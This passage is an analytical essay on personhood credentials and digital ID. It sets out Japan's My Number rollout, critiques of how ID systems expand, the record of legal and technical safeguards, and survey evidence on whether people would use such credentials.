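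Japan shows how a government can expand the use of a voluntary ID card. About 77% of the population had applied for a My Number card by 2023. In a poll that July, 58% of respondents opposed using it for healthcare. By then, officials had linked over 7,400 people to someone else's health information. The government still replaced health insurance cards with the My Number card in December 2024.

A personhood credential removes one incentive for this kind of expansion. A shared number is useful to a second agency because it links the agency's files to the first agency's, and separate pseudonyms don't allow that. But more websites could still ask for the credential. A forum, a newspaper and a petition site could each start requiring it even though they couldn't link their records, and a person without a credential would lose access to all three.

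### Critics, supporters and the safeguards that held

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that zero-knowledge proofs reduce what each check reveals but do not limit how often people have to pass one or what a website may demand. If checks become easy for most people, websites have less reason to keep an alternative for those who find them difficult.

Diehm and Royer, of the research group New Design Congress, go further and argue that digital identity makes whole societies brittle. They cite occupied parts of Ukraine, where by their account invaders have searched captured databases for civilians to kill. They also cite the searchable citizenship database that the US government unveiled in June 2025, which officials use to check voter rolls and eligibility for benefits. It draws on Social Security records, which few people in 1936 would have expected to be used this way.

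Some of their other examples have little to do with identity cards. Australia's Robodebt scandal, for instance, arose from a faulty method of estimating income. But this does not weaken their main point that a safeguard relying on officials' good behaviour fails when the officials change. Diehm and Royer still call the need for trustworthy digital identity more pressing than ever. They want designers to keep a person's identifiers separate, as service-specific pseudonyms do, so that one breach is not catastrophic.

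Supporters can point to people whom ID has helped. The World Bank gives the example of informal workers in Thailand, who could apply online for emergency cash and receive it directly because the government had linked digital IDs to bank and e-wallet accounts. Without a digital check, people often have to deal with a slow official who wants a bribe. This argument is strong for welfare payments, where the state has to know whom it is paying, but much weaker for a forum, which makes no payments and can let people in without a check.

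Legal limits on how an ID can be used have the worst record, because legislatures can relax the limits they pass, as they did in both India and the United States. Promises that a system would stay voluntary failed wherever a government later tied essential services to it. Estonia's access logs have a better record, though they have not been tested by a government that wanted to ignore them. Technical separation is the hardest safeguard to reverse, because an agency cannot combine records that share no identifier, but a government can still order a new version of the software. None of these safeguards helps a person whose fingerprint won't scan at a ration shop. She needs someone there with the authority to serve her anyway.

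### Whether people would use the credentials

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*. Participants watched a short explanatory video, then discussed using a personhood credential for banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks.

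Governments were the most trusted issuers in all six settings, followed by non-profit organisations. Participants liked government documents because they were familiar. But some preferred private issuers for social media and chatbots, and one said that using a government credential on social media would give the government another way to watch her. One woman who had heard of World preferred email verification because she knew what information it kept, whereas she could not tell how much privacy she would have after an iris scan, and because she lived too far from an Orb, World's iris scanner.

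Several participants saw a personal benefit. A woman who earned money from online surveys thought bots were taking her places, and a keen gamer was tired of playing against them. To stop people from sharing credentials, participants proposed repeated face or fingerprint checks and blocks on unfamiliar locations. These measures would again leave some legitimate holders unable to use their credentials when they needed them. One participant's father had become hard to identify by fingerprint after years of construction work.

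The sample is small and unusual. Of the participants, 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology. Answers about banks and employers' background checks are also partly about ordinary digital ID, because in both settings the institution needs to know who someone is.

The same problem affects DiResta's survey from November 2025, in which over 75% of respondents said they would use credentials for finance or medicine but only about 25% for social media. People already show ID at a bank, so a credential would change little there, but on social media it would add a check where most people now face none. DiResta adds that Americans' openness depends on the credentials remaining optional. She gave these figures ahead of the full results, without the sample size or the wording of the questions, and the wording could matter a great deal because few respondents have ever seen such a product.

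People can also support a rule that they are unwilling to comply with. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), about 71% of Americans favour age checks for social media accounts, nearly three times the share who said in DiResta's survey that they would use a credential on social media. The two surveys covered different things, but some people evidently want checks for others that they would rather avoid themselves. The same paper warns that surveys may not distinguish people's attitudes towards a technology from what they will do.

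High uptake is a poor measure of acceptance when people have no alternative. Pakistan tied a poverty relief programme to its national ID, and the number of adults with an ID rose by 72% in four years. Larkin and DiResta found fairly high adoption in the countries they studied whether or not the law made the ID compulsory, probably because people needed it for services. A forum that wanted to know whether its members accepted a personhood credential would have to offer them another way in, such as a small deposit or a waiting period, and count how many chose each.
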